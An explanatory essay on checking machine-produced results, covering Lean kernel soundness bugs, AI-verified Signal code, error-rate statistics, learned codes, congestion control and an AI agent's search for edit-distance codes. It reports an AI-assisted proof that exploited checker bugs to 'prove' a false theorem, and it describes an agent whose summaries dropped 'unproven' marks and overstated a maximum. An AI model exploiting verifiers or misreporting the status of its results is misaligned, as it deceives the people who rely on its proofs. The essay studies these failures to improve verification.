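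A more serious fault became public three days later. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians believe the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved it. According to the Lean project's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" on 25 July. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and it relied on an error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour.

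This fault survived export, so comparator alone didn't protect against it. A second checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug. But according to the notes Lean (2026) published with the fix, a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Kumar demonstrated this with a nanoda bug that someone else had reported and its developers had just fixed. Anyone still running the older nanoda would have seen both checkers accept a false theorem.

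Two separately written checkers are still very good protection against honest mistakes, because one accidental error would have to trigger a different bug in each. They protect less well against a search that is rewarded whenever its proof passes, because it can look for the two bugs one at a time and then combine them. Bugs that developers have already fixed are the easiest to find, since the fixes are public. A report that a proof "passed Lean" should therefore give the version of every checker, and a proof that passed before the July fixes should be checked again.

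Rechecking proofs is quick. On Lean's public test page, a checker named lean4lean checks all of Mathlib in about 40 minutes, rejects all 97 invalid test cases, and accepts 143 of the 150 valid ones. The seven wrong rejections would waste time but couldn't let a false theorem through. However, lean4lean is weaker as a second check than these results suggest, because it is derived directly from the official kernel. According to the page, it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda was useful in July because of its separate treatment of definitions.

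In the notes for its August release, Lean (2026) listed fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five survived export. The September notes, also from Lean (2026), add three more soundness issues, found by AI-driven adversarial testing. These discoveries are hard to interpret, because they mean that fewer bugs remain but also that there were more than most users had assumed. Both July notices describe the danger as a malicious program, so I would not expect ordinary proofs from before the fixes to be false. I am less confident about proofs written by a machine that was rewarded for getting them accepted.

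### The compiled code of Signal

The largest recent example of machine-checked cryptography concerns security. Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. The researchers worked on the compiled program because a proof about a protocol on paper can't reveal an error that a programmer or compiler introduces later.

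EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind verified a small command-line program linked to libsignal, Signal's reference implementation, and not the whole app. The proofs cover how two people set up a session and exchange messages, but not how keys are generated. If a faulty generator produced keys that an attacker could guess, the attacker could read the messages without contradicting any of the theorems.

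According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean contain the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the individual instructions in the program. The announcement gives a lower total of over three million lines. Lean's kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to read it. People do have to trust the definitions of what security means and what each processor instruction does, which take up about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof.

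ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification and that the agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for closer human review. The work took four weeks, and most of the effort went into specifications. The researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The Indian Express quotes Swarat Chaudhuri as telling reporters that he didn't want a world in which "AI is generating the goals and AI is generating the proofs".

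The theorems are of two kinds, which differ in strength. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the right key, and it limits the attacker to a fixed list of moves. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and allows any efficient attack, then bounds its chance of success under stated assumptions about the underlying ciphers. Against attackers with ordinary computers, Signal has computational proofs that messages are secret and authentic, that old messages stay safe after someone compromises a device, and that secrecy is recovered afterwards. Against a future quantum computer, it has only a symbolic proof that the initial handshake stays secret.

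The team also tested whether its specifications could be used to distinguish good code from bad by putting two long-repaired bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem. These proofs are better evidence than a failed attempt to prove those versions secure, which might only have meant that the agents were stuck. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they analysed.

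None of this shows that Signal's protocol is optimal. The theorems don't compare it with any other protocol, and equivalent theorems could hold for a version that padded every message with a thousand useless bytes. In an optimality claim, work of this kind would establish that a design belongs to the class of secure protocols. Separate theorems would be needed for the number of bits it sends and for the converse, that no protocol in the class sends fewer.

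### Bugs that the proof doesn't cover

Users run a whole program, and the theorem may cover only part of it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives an unusually clear example. It comes from data compression, not cryptography. Ten AI agents had written a compression library, lean-zip, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (Taken alone, that would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged both times.)

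The tester gave the code to a Claude agent without its theorems or documentation, because a model that knew the code was verified might give up early, as Mythos Preview at first did with AES. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on deliberately strange inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive-file reader, which no theorem covered and which a 156-byte file could crash. The other was in the Lean runtime, the C++ software that every compiled Lean program depends on.

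The archive bug was in unverified code, and a further theorem could have prevented it. An earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof, similarly found errors in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes. The runtime bug is a harder problem because lean-zip's proofs assume that the runtime works.

Error-correcting codes have this boundary too. The formal theorem is about a generator matrix that someone typed or imported into Lean, while the disk or radio uses a matrix from another file. The checker should compare the two matrices bit by bit, along with any row or column order that the encoder relies on.

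## Testing by simulation and measurement

Someone found the lean-zip bugs by running the program, and many designs can be checked only by running them. A test estimates how well a design performs under stated conditions, and a bad enough result refutes a claim. But no number of tests can prove a converse, which is a limit on every possible design, because tests cover only designs that somebody has built.

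### Counting errors

The usual measure for a code on a noisy channel is the block error rate, the share of transmitted blocks that the receiver decodes to the wrong message. A simulation draws a random message, encodes it, adds random noise, decodes the result and compares the decoded message with the original.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of errors seen. If a tester repeats the same run, the error count varies by about its square root. A run with 100 errors is uncertain by about ±10 errors, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly ±20 percent. Collecting 100 errors takes about 100,000 blocks at a block error rate of one in a thousand, but 100 billion blocks at one in a billion, or about 116 days on a simulator that decodes 10,000 blocks a second.

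A test run with no errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of N clean blocks in a row is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5 percent when pN is about 3. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 10^−9, a tester therefore needs about 3 billion clean blocks. If one error turns up, the tester needs about 4.7 billion blocks in total. A million clean blocks support only a claim of fewer than three errors per million.

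Comparing two codes often takes more data than people expect. Suppose two codes are simulated over the same number of blocks, with 100 errors for one and 120 for the other. The difference of 20 has a standard error of about 15 (the square root of 100 + 120), so two equally good codes could easily produce it.

Automated search makes random error in simulations more misleading. If a system simulates 1,000 equally good codes and each should make 100 errors on average, the luckiest will make about 70 and look 30 percent better than it is. The winner therefore needs a new simulation with fresh noise, and its error rate should be estimated from that simulation alone.

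### Error floors and rare failures

A code's error rate usually falls steeply as the channel gets less noisy, but the curve can flatten out, which engineers call an error floor. Extending the steep part of the curve to error rates that nobody has simulated can therefore make the code look better than it is.

Suppose a long linear code has a single codeword of weight 4, and all its other nonzero codewords are much heavier. Every codeword then differs from some other codeword in only four places. If the channel flips exactly two of those four bits, the receiver has to guess between the two codewords. With flip probability p, this happens in about 6p² of blocks, and half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is at least about 3p². Cutting p tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, reduces these errors only a hundredfold, from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in a million. In a code with minimum distance 20, a wrong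 choice takes at least ten flips, so the same cut would reduce errors about ten-billionfold.

An exact distance check would reveal the light codeword, but a simulation on a very noisy channel wouldn't, because other failures would be far more common there. However, some error floors come from the decoder. Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, whose checks each involve only a few bits, normally use a decoder that improves its guess in rounds. This decoder can get stuck on certain small noise patterns even when the right codeword is the closest one, and computing the minimum distance doesn't reveal those patterns.

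Plain simulation can take too long when failures are rare. For example, suppose a sender repeats a bit three times and the receiver takes the majority. If each copy flips with probability 0.001, decoding fails about three times in a million, so collecting 100 failures takes about 33 million blocks. In such cases, testers use importance sampling. They simulate noise that causes more failures, then weight each failure by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

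If the tester simulates a flip probability of 1/2 instead, each of the eight flip patterns has a simulated probability of 1/8. A given pattern with two flips has a real probability of about one in a million, so the tester divides that by 1/8 and counts each such failure as 8 millionths. Three of the eight patterns have two flips, so the average is 3/8 of 8 millionths, or 3 millionths, which is the correct failure rate. The pattern with three flips adds almost nothing. A thousand simulated blocks give a precision of about ±8 percent.

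This works well because the tester knows which patterns cause failures. In the code with the hidden light codeword, a tester who concentrated the noise on other positions might never draw the pattern that matters. The estimate would settle far too low, and nothing in the output would show it. A checker should ask how the tester chose the noise, and compare the method with plain simulation at an error rate where both are feasible.

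All these figures also assume that the simulated noise resembles the real noise. Receiving three billion blocks without errors when there is little noise doesn't put an upper bound on the error rate during a thunderstorm.

### Distance from the limit

A measured error rate doesn't reveal how much better another code could do. For that, the tester needs a limit for the same channel.

The best-known limit is capacity, the highest rate at which long enough codes can make the error rate arbitrarily small. A binary symmetric channel flips each bit independently with the same probability. When that probability is 0.11, the capacity is almost exactly half a message bit per transmitted bit, or 250 message bits in a block of 500. But no code of length 500 can carry 250 bits with an error rate of 10^−3. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked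 out how much a finite length lowers the achievable rate.

The cost comes from variation in the number of flips. A block of 500 bits has 55 flips on average, with a standard deviation of 7. To fail in only one block in a thousand, a code has to cope with about 3.09 standard deviations more than the average, or 21.6 extra flips. Near the average, each extra flip multiplies the number of possible flip patterns by about eight, which costs about three message bits. The total cost is about 65 bits. The full formula, known as the normal approximation, is

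message bits ≈ nC − √(nV) · Q⁻¹(ε) + ½ log₂ n.

Here n is the length, C is the capacity, ε is the permitted error rate, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations, 3.09. V, the channel dispersion, measures how much the channel varies and is 0.89. The formula gives 250 − 65 + 4.5, or about 189 message bits. Without the last term, which the paper's abstract leaves out, it gives 185.

The normal approximation is not a bound, so a code that carries 190 bits wouldn't contradict any theorem. The converse in this case is a version of sphere packing that allows for decoding errors. A decoder assigns each of the 2^500 possible received words to a codeword. For a codeword to be decoded correctly 99.9 percent of the time, the decoder must assign it enough of the words likely to be received when it is sent. The smallest sufficient set contains all the words within 77 flips of the codeword and about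 a fifth of those at 78 flips, or about 2^306.7 words in total. There is room for at most 2^193.3 such sets, so no code carries more than 193 message bits. The same limit holds if the error rate is an average over codewords. Polyanskiy and colleagues show that a randomly chosen code can come within three or four bits of the converse, but their argument doesn't supply a decoder that would finish in reasonable time.

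If a system reports a code with 200 message bits and a measured error rate of 10^−3, the simulation is wrong, because 200 bits exceeds the converse bound. A report of 191 bits could be correct, since it is above the approximate limit but below the converse bound. A code with 170 message bits reaches only 68 percent of capacity but 90 percent of the approximate limit, and no code could improve on it by more than 23 bits.

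*Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) recommends the normal approximation as a target for code designers, but meeting that target doesn't prove a code optimal. Polyanskiy and colleagues call the approximation excellent above length 200 for the channel in this example, though harder cases require a length of 800. For channels with Gaussian noise, *On the Evaluation of the Polyanskiy-Poor-Verdu Converse Bound for Finite Blocklength Coding* (2014) explains why the approximation tends to fall below the converse bound.

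Using capacity alone can also distort comparisons between codes of different lengths. Polyanskiy and colleagues found that a family of LDPC codes seemed to get closer to optimal as they grew longer, but the codes achieved about the same fraction of the limit for their length at every length. They estimated that about half the gap between capacity and the best codes of the time came from finite length, so no better code could have closed that half.

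### Learned codes and decoders

Some recent codes come from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together, one to encode messages and the other to decode them after simulated noise is added. The error rate depends on both the code and the decoder, so a tester has to separate their effects.

*Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training* (2025) compares a learned code that turns 4 message bits into 7 with the Hamming code of the same size. It tests each code with the learned decoder and with a maximum-likelihood decoder, which picks the codeword most likely to have produced the received word. All four combinations had the same block error rate. The two codes also have the same distances between codewords.

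A counting argument, rather than the simulation, proves that the learned code is optimal. Its 16 codewords differ from each other in at least 3 bits, so the balls of radius 1 around them are disjoint and contain 16 × 8 = 128 words, which is every binary word of length 7. A maximum-likelihood decoder therefore corrects any single flip and no other errors. For any code of the same size, a decoder must divide the same 128 words among 16 codewords. At most 16 of those words can equal their codeword, and the other 112 are at least one flip away. In the learned code, all 112 are exactly one flip away, so no code of its size has a lower error rate on a binary symmetric channel. A checker can also run the neural decoder on all 128 words, which is quicker than a simulation and leaves no sampling error.

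At larger sizes, the choice of decoder for the classical code can decide the comparison. Polar codes provably reach capacity as their length grows, using a fast decoder called successive cancellation. According to *Latent-attention Based Transformer for Near ML Polar Decoding in Short-code Regime* (2025), this decoder performs much worse than maximum likelihood at finite lengths. A learned code may therefore beat a polar code with successive cancellation only because it has a better decoder. The paper presents a transformer that decodes short polar codes almost as well as maximum likelihood. If all messages are equally likely, no decoder can beat maximum likelihood on a fixed code, so the limit on the transformer's performance is already known.

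Maximum-likelihood decoding is usually too slow to run on longer codes, but a tester can estimate how much a better decoder would help. After each failure on a binary symmetric channel, the tester checks whether the decoder returned a codeword closer to the received word than the sent codeword is. If so, a maximum-likelihood decoder would have failed too. If this is true of 92 failures out of 100, then, apart from sampling error, a better decoder could remove at most 8 percent of the failures, and any further improvement would require a better code.

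The comparison should also account for computation. A neural decoder may do thousands of multiplications for each bit. A fair test would allow the classical decoder a similar amount of computation, for example by using a list decoder, which keeps many candidate messages instead of one. *Mutli-Level Autoencoder* (2025) reports that an earlier learned scheme, TurboAE, had lower error rates than several traditional codes at moderate lengths. That result doesn't establish an advantage for the same amount of computation unless the decoders were compared on that basis.

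The two codes should also carry the same number of message bits, since a code that carries fewer can protect them better. If they can't, Polyanskiy and colleagues suggest finding the worst channel on which each code still meets the required error rate, then dividing the code's rate by the best possible rate for that channel and length.

A learned code may also work only on the channel it was trained on. The review *Towards Self-Organizing Channel Coding in 6G-Enabled IoT Networks* (2026) notes that end-to-end training often needs simulated data that matches the target channel, and that it remains unclear what the networks have learned. A tester should therefore vary the level and type of noise, and report results from outside the training range separately.

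*Code Rate Optimization via Neural Polar Decoders* (Aharoni, Huleihel and colleagues, 2025) covers channels for which nobody has a model. Its system treats the channel as a black box, estimates how much information gets through, and adjusts the input to increase that amount. This is useful for design, but without a model a checker can't compute the channel's capacity, and so can't tell how far the resulting code falls short of it.

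### Machine-designed congestion control

Each computer on a shared internet link uses congestion control rules to determine when to send data, usually without information about the link's speed or how many other computers are using it. Sending too much causes queues and packet loss, while sending too little leaves capacity unused. Researchers evaluate these rules mostly by simulation.

*TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) introduced Remy, a program that designs congestion-control rules. Remy's web page claims that these rules perform better and are fairer than the most sophisticated human designs, but the paper makes clear that this depends on the network.

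The user gives Remy a range of networks, a traffic pattern and an objective, such as log(throughput) − δ · log(delay), where δ sets how much delay matters. Each sender tracks how fast acknowledgments arrive, how fast it sent the packets they acknowledge, and how the latest round-trip time compares with the shortest so far. The protocol is a table of rules that turns these three numbers into a limit on unacknowledged packets and a minimum gap between packets. Remy begins with one rule and simulates it on at least 16 networks drawn from the range. It tries about 100 changes to the most-used rule, keeps the best, and occasionally splits a busy rule into eight. The general-purpose protocols each took three to five CPU-days to generate and have between 162 and 204 rules.

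Winstein and Balakrishnan tested the protocols in a different simulator, ns-2, so that a protocol couldn't profit from quirks of the one that had shaped it. On a 15-megabit link with eight senders, a Remy protocol had 1.7 times the median throughput of Cubic, a widely used human design, and cut the median queueing delay by a factor of 3.4. Over a recorded Verizon mobile link, which was outside the design range, it had 2.2 times the throughput of another human design, Vegas, but more than twice the queueing delay. In a data-centre simulation, a protocol that Remy had optimized only for throughput roughly matched its human-designed rival, DCTCP, but its average round trip took 34 milliseconds instead of 7.5. (DCTCP also had help from the router.)

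None of these comparisons includes a converse. A year later, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues acknowledged in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* that a Remy protocol offers no assurance of being near the optimum except where it approaches an upper bound on performance. Their bound was an imaginary "omniscient" protocol that knows the whole network and exactly when each sender starts and stops, so it can immediately give every sender a fair share without any queue. In a test with two senders on a 32-megabit link, a Remy protocol came within 5 percent of this bound on throughput and 10 percent on delay, which leaves little room for a better protocol in that setting. Real senders lack the omniscient protocol's knowledge, so the best achievable performance may lie anywhere between the Remy protocol's and the bound.

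Most of the study concerns protocols that run on networks unlike those Remy designed them for:

| Designed for | Tested with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One or two senders | 100 senders | Large queueing delays or repeated packet loss |
| Round trips of exactly 150 ms | Round trips under 50 ms | Drastically worse performance |
| Round trips of 145–155 ms | Round trips of 1–300 ms | About as good as a protocol designed for 50–250 ms |
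| One bottleneck link | Two bottleneck links | 17 percent less throughput than a protocol designed for two |
| Rivals running the same protocol | Rivals running ordinary TCP | Less than a fair share of the link |

These results would have been hard to guess in advance. Widening the design range by a few milliseconds almost completely removed one weakness, while a wrong assumption about the number of senders greatly reduced performance. Sivaraman and colleagues also designed a protocol for link speeds from 1 to 1,000 megabits per second. Between 22 and 44 megabits per second, it came within 3 percent of the throughput of a protocol designed for just that range, but its queueing delay was 46 percent higher. A protocol that works on many networks may therefore not be the best for a particular one, so the two claims need separate tests. These questions remain unsettled, and Mazilu, Giacomoni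 and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, still describe learned congestion control as being in its early days.

Average results can also hide severe failures. Conference slides by Agarwal, Seshan and colleagues (2024), for *Towards provably performant congestion control*, give examples of such failures in widely studied human designs. With a 9-kilobyte buffer, Cubic can use only 2 percent of a link's capacity. A simulation reveals this problem only if it includes such a buffer.

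One alternative is to design the protocol together with a proof. *Automating network heuristic design and analysis* (Agarwal, Arun and colleagues, 2022) presents CCmatic, a tool that searches for an algorithm that works for every behaviour a network model allows. Like one of the searches for counting protocols, it learns from counterexamples, which here are network behaviours that defeat a proposed algorithm. CCmatic rediscovered a recent algorithm with proven high utilization and bounded delay, and found new variants with different trade-offs between throughput and delay. These guarantees cover far more cases than any simulation, but they apply only within the model.

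Agarwal and colleagues report that their method also led them to prove fundamental impossibility results. According to UT Austin's *“Solving” Congestion Control*, a theorem shows that every delay-limiting algorithm so far can starve one of its users of bandwidth on paths that are common on the internet. This happens because the algorithms all converge to a steady delay, so an algorithm that avoids starvation must not converge this way. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan derive a related limit in *Contracts*. Senders can't see one another's traffic, so they infer their fair shares from signals such as packet loss. The choice of signal and its meaning determines several measures of long-run performance.

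### Randomness tests and trained attackers

Developers of a new cipher often report that its output passes statistical tests for randomness. These tests count ones and zeros, measure runs of equal bits and look for repeated patterns. A cipher that fails badly has a real defect, but passing is very weak evidence of security because the tests don't use what an attacker knows.

Suppose a scheme generates a stream of bits by running AES with a key of all zeros, then adds the stream to the message. The ciphertext passes any standard randomness test, but anyone who knows the design can generate the same stream and read the message. The tests miss this flaw because a test suite is a fixed list of general checks and includes no attack written for this particular cipher.

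Resisting attack by a trained neural network is also weak evidence, for the same reason. In 2002, Ido Kanter, Wolfgang Kinzel and Eran Kanter proposed that two people could agree on a secret key by synchronizing two small neural networks in public. Both networks receive the same random inputs, and the two people announce the outputs. Each network adjusts its weights when the outputs agree, until the two sets of weights are identical and can serve as the key. An eavesdropper who trains a third network on the same messages usually falls behind, because the two legitimate networks adjust to each other and the third can't influence them.

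Alexander Klimov, Anton Mityagin and Adi Shamir soon explained why that eavesdropper fails, then broke the scheme in three other ways. In one attack, the eavesdropper keeps a population of networks. Each announced output is compatible with several internal states, so the eavesdropper copies each network once for every possible state and discards the copies that predict later outputs badly. The original experiment had correctly measured how well one type of attacker did.

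In 2016, Martín Abadi and David Andersen trained neural networks to encrypt messages. One network encrypted a short message with a shared key, a second decrypted it, and a third tried to read it without the key. The first two learned to communicate, while the third did little better than guessing. Abadi and Andersen also trained new attackers against the finished scheme, a better test than relying on the attacker from the original training. But all the attackers were neural networks, and the experiment included no conventional cryptanalysis.

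The average number of wrong bits is also a poor measure of secrecy. An attacker who guesses a 16-bit message at random gets eight bits wrong on average. If the scheme always reveals the first bit and hides the rest perfectly, the average is still 7.5, close to that of random guessing. Yet the leak would be a complete break for anyone who uses the first bit to say yes or no. Abadi and Andersen's networks used a fresh random key as long as the message, a setting in which the one-time pad already gives perfect secrecy against every attacker.

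## What a failed search for a better design shows

Designers of codes and circuits who report that they looked for a better design and found none offer the same kind of evidence as an attacker who looks for a weakness in a scheme and finds none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a better design if one existed. Suppose there is an even chance that a better code exists. If a search that would find it 95 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If the search would find it only 10 percent of the time, the chance barely falls, to about 47 percent.

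Searches can miss better designs even in tiny problems. Suppose a program collects five-bit words at distance 3 or more from each other, adding one word at a time and never removing any. If it starts with 00000 and 11111, it stops there, because every other word has at most two ones or at most two zeros and so is too close to one of these. Replacing 11111 with 11100, 00111 and 11011 would give four words. The failed search therefore shows that nothing can be added to the original pair, but not that two is the maximum.

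Several mistakes of this kind occurred on a larger scale in Yeung's five-week project on edit-distance codes. The project is unusually informative because the paper devotes as much space to the wrong conclusions as to the records.

### Words that stay three edits apart

The project's main goal was to find the largest set of six-letter words over a four-letter alphabet in which any two words are at least three edits apart. Such words can serve as DNA barcodes that remain identifiable after a single error. Yeung chose the problem, set the rules for checking and redirected the work between sessions. Claude Opus 5, running as a coding agent, wrote the search and checking programs and ran existing solvers.

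Brock University's *A Table of Bounds on Optimal Fixed-Length Quaternary Edit-Metric Codes* shows the largest known code growing from 108 words in 2008 to 111 in 2010 and 114 in 2012. The upper bound of 176 dates from 2005 and has a short proof. Codewords that begin with the same letter are still at least three edits apart after that letter is deleted. A set of five-letter words that far apart has at most 44 members, so at most 44 codewords can share a first letter. With four possible first letters, the limit is 4 × 44 = 176.

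The agent turned the problem into a graph with one point for each of the 4,096 possible words and a link between any two that are fewer than three edits apart. A valid code is a set of points with no links between them. ReduMIS, a strong solver for this kind of problem, found a code of 113 words but none larger, matching the size that Weindel and Heckel had reported.

Requiring the code to be symmetric makes the search smaller. In the class that produced the record, the code must stay the same under three exchanges of letters: 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, and 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. A code that contains 000323 must also contain 111232, 222101 and 333010. The 4,096 words fall into 1,024 such groups of four, and a code must include all of a group or none of it. Three groups are unusable because they contain alternating words that are too close together. For example, one contains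 both 010101 and 101010, which are only two edits apart (delete the first 0 and add a 0 at the end). The program therefore chooses among 1,021 groups instead of 4,096 words.

Requiring symmetry can't produce a false record, because any symmetric code is also a valid code for the original problem. But the largest code may not have the chosen symmetry, so the project had to try many kinds of symmetry. The four letters can be rearranged in 24 ways, with or without reading every word backwards, and the symmetry requirements built from these operations fall into 33 classes.

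Within a class, the agent's programs used local search. They start with some code and repeatedly remove one group to make room for two, like the step that rescues the five-bit example. When no such move is available, they swap one group for another and try again. This method found a code of 120 words and improved twelve other entries in the table:

| Length, distance | Listed before | New record | Upper bound | Runs that reached the record |
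|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 114 | 120 | 176 | 8 of 96 |
| 7, 3 | 356 | 364 | 614 | 2 of 26 |
| 8, 3 | 1,132 | 1,148 | 2,340 | 1 of 20 |
| 9, 3 | 3,451 | 3,760 | 9,360 | 2 of 7 |
| 6, 4 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 3 of 3 |
| 7, 4 | 65 | 72 | 128 | 11 of 11 |
| 8, 4 | 176 | 200 | 512 | 2 of 24 |
| 9, 4 | 495 | 520 | 2,048 | 4 of 10 |
| 7, 5 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 13 of 13 |
| 8, 5 | 38 | 44 | 96 | 2 of 10 |
| 9, 5 | 97 | 100 | 384 | 4 of 4 |
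| 8, 6 | 14 | 16 | 32 | 8 of 8 |
| 9, 6 | 27 | 32 | 128 | 2 of 2 |

The runs lasted from under half a minute to half an hour, and each started from a different random point. At length 8 and distance 3, nineteen of twenty runs failed to reach the record, so a researcher who stopped after five runs would probably have reported a smaller code.

### Three wrong conclusions

The summary mentioned at the start wrongly presented 112 words as the best for every kind of symmetry. Three weeks later, the project found its first record, a code of 116 words. The figure of 112 came from an exact solver, but the agent's program could express only 22 of the 33 symmetry classes. Of the 60 cases it could express, it skipped the 15 with the least symmetry because of a size limit.

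In some of the remaining cases, the solver didn't finish and returned the best code it had found. The results file marked these values as unproven, but the summary left the mark out. Three of the cases were the same problem with the letters renamed, so they must have the same maximum, but the file gave 100, 92 and 8. The true maximum is now known to be at least 120. Anyone who relied on the summary had no reason to look at those cases again, and the project lost three weeks.

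A later sweep found the 116-word code but gave too low a maximum for the class that turned out to hold the record. The agent ran a Python local-search program four times on each class, for 128 seconds per run. All four runs on the record-holding class ended at 112, and the agent recorded this as the maximum for the class. When it later ran the same program ten times for ten minutes each, five of the runs reached 116. A second Claude session, which audited the project's files without sharing the first one's context, wrote its own version of a published local-search method. That version reached 116 within a minute in every run, and 120 in two of six runs.

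The agreement between the four original runs was weak evidence that no better design existed. Even the project's fastest program, a C rewrite of the second session's method, reached 120 in only 8 of 96 one-minute runs. At that rate, four runs would all miss it about 71 percent of the time, and it would take 35 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. The Python program never reached 120, however long it ran.

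At length 7, the best known code had 356 words, and the Python program reached 355. The agent concluded in its notes that the symmetry method "did not transfer" to that length, but later added that the cause might be the search rather than the problem. On the same graphs, the C program soon found codes of 358 and 359 words, and after 26 more short runs it found one of 364.

### Why checking the output wasn't enough

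The project required two separately written verifiers to accept every code, the software to reproduce known values before it was used on new problems, and every saved result to pass verification again in a fresh process. The 120-word code passed these tests, and anyone can repeat them with the published list of words.

A verifier can't detect a false upper limit on code size, though. The 112-word code was valid and would pass every test. The mistake was the conclusion that the class held nothing larger, and the verifier had no larger code to check. In later sessions, the agent didn't reread all the earlier ones, so it treated the recorded conclusions as settled and searched elsewhere. Yeung adds that the agent wrote conclusions faster than its supervisor reread them. The first correction to the list of symmetry classes raised the number from 22 to 30 but was still incomplete, and separate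 review sessions had to point out the last three.

The checks on codes were also less complete than the project's own label, "verifier-first", suggests. The verifier meant to supply the correct answers didn't cover this family of problems until ten days after the 116-word record.

### Measuring the strength of a search

To interpret a failed search, a checker needs to know how likely the search was to succeed. The checker can't get that figure from the open problem, because nobody knows whether a better solution exists. Yeung therefore proposes adding a calibration problem to every batch, one whose answer is at least partly known from another source.

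The project calibrated its search programs on the original problem without any symmetry requirement, for which ReduMIS had found 113 words. That number isn't the maximum, but a program that falls far short of it searches poorly. One batch of 15 cases that the project hadn't examined before gave plausible results of up to 100 words. But the same program found only 99 words on the calibration problem, so the results reflected the program's weakness more than the cases themselves, and the project discarded the batch.

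A fixed pass mark would have caused trouble. After a repair, the program scored 110 on the calibration problem in 60 core-minutes (one processor core working for an hour). The sweep that found the 116-word code scored 109 in 20 core-minutes, so a pass mark of 110 would have thrown out the project's first record. Yeung instead compares each run with what the repaired program achieves for the same amount of computing:

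| Core-minutes | Repaired program | Program before repair |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 109 | 99 |
| 15 | 109 | – |
| 20 | 109 | – |
| 60 | 110 | – |

At six core-minutes, the unrepaired program was ten words below the curve, a clear sign of a fault. But the curve is almost flat, so results on the calibration problem barely differ between a search with enough computing and one with far too little. The sweep that recorded 112 for the winning class passed its calibration. Yeung judges that the check detects a broken solver but not one given too little computing.

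A good calibration score on one problem may also be a poor predictor of performance on another. The C program beat ReduMIS at length 8, finding 1,148 words against at most 1,132, but lost at length 9, with 3,724 against 3,760. Computing time is a poor predictor too. At length 6, fifteen ten-minute runs of the C program all stopped at 116, while thirty one-minute runs reached 120 four times, seemingly because a run that goes wrong early doesn't recover.

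Running a search on equivalent problems can reveal errors even when the right answer is unknown. For example, if a code stays the same when 0 and 1 trade places, renaming 0 and 1 as 2 and 3, and 2 and 3 as 0 and 1, gives a code of equal size that stays the same when 2 and 3 trade places. The largest codes with these two symmetries therefore have the same size, and a search that reports different sizes has missed a larger code for at least one of them. In the discarded batch, six problems that were equivalent in this way gave 88, 87, 86, 84, 88 and 83. Since a code of 88 words exists for all six, at least four of the results were too low. The same test would have flagged the results of 100, 92 and 8 in the earlier sweep. Agreement is less informative, because every run may stop at the same size below the maximum, as four did at 112.

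Yeung also recommends recording unproven solver results as unknown and rechecking settled conclusions on a schedule. The project had neither rule until 7 September 2026. A safer note on the winning class would have read "four runs of 128 seconds with the Python program, best 112, maximum unknown".

### What the project proved

Each of the thirteen records shows that a code of that size exists, and the project lowered no upper bound. One of its checked DRAT certificates is for the claim that 112 is the maximum size of a code unchanged by all twelve even rearrangements of the letters. For four of the new records (30, 20, 16 and 32 words), exact solvers reported that no larger code has the same symmetry, but nobody has checked certificates for these results. Codes with less symmetry could still be larger, up to the general upper bound, which is 32 at length 6 and distance 4.

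It is also unknown whether a code can have more than 120 words. A numerical upper bound for the winning class is about 180 words, which is weaker than the known bound of 176. Sizes in this class go up in steps of four, and no run reached 124, but it is unclear how likely the runs were to find such a code if one exists. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance, 96 runs would all miss it 91 percent of the time.

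The project is a single case study with one supervisor and one family of problems. Yeung didn't count the agent's intermediate conclusions as it wrote them, so the three errors don't give an error rate. Some negative conclusions held up after further searching. The logs come from the system under study, although they are public, along with the codes, the verifiers and the faulty sweep. The remedies haven't been tested outside this project. People also leave the word "unproven" out of summaries and stop after four runs, so the same mistakes could happen without a language model.

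Yeung points out that the earlier records may have lasted partly because few people had tried to beat them. So although the old record of 114 had stood for 14 years, it may not have been close to the maximum.

### Years without an attack

Cryptographers rely on failed searches more than coding theorists do, because most practical schemes depend on problems that nobody has proved hard. The main evidence for a scheme's security is therefore that nobody has broken it, but even ten years without a break is weak evidence if only a few people spent a few weeks trying. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness that an AI model then found in about 60 hours.

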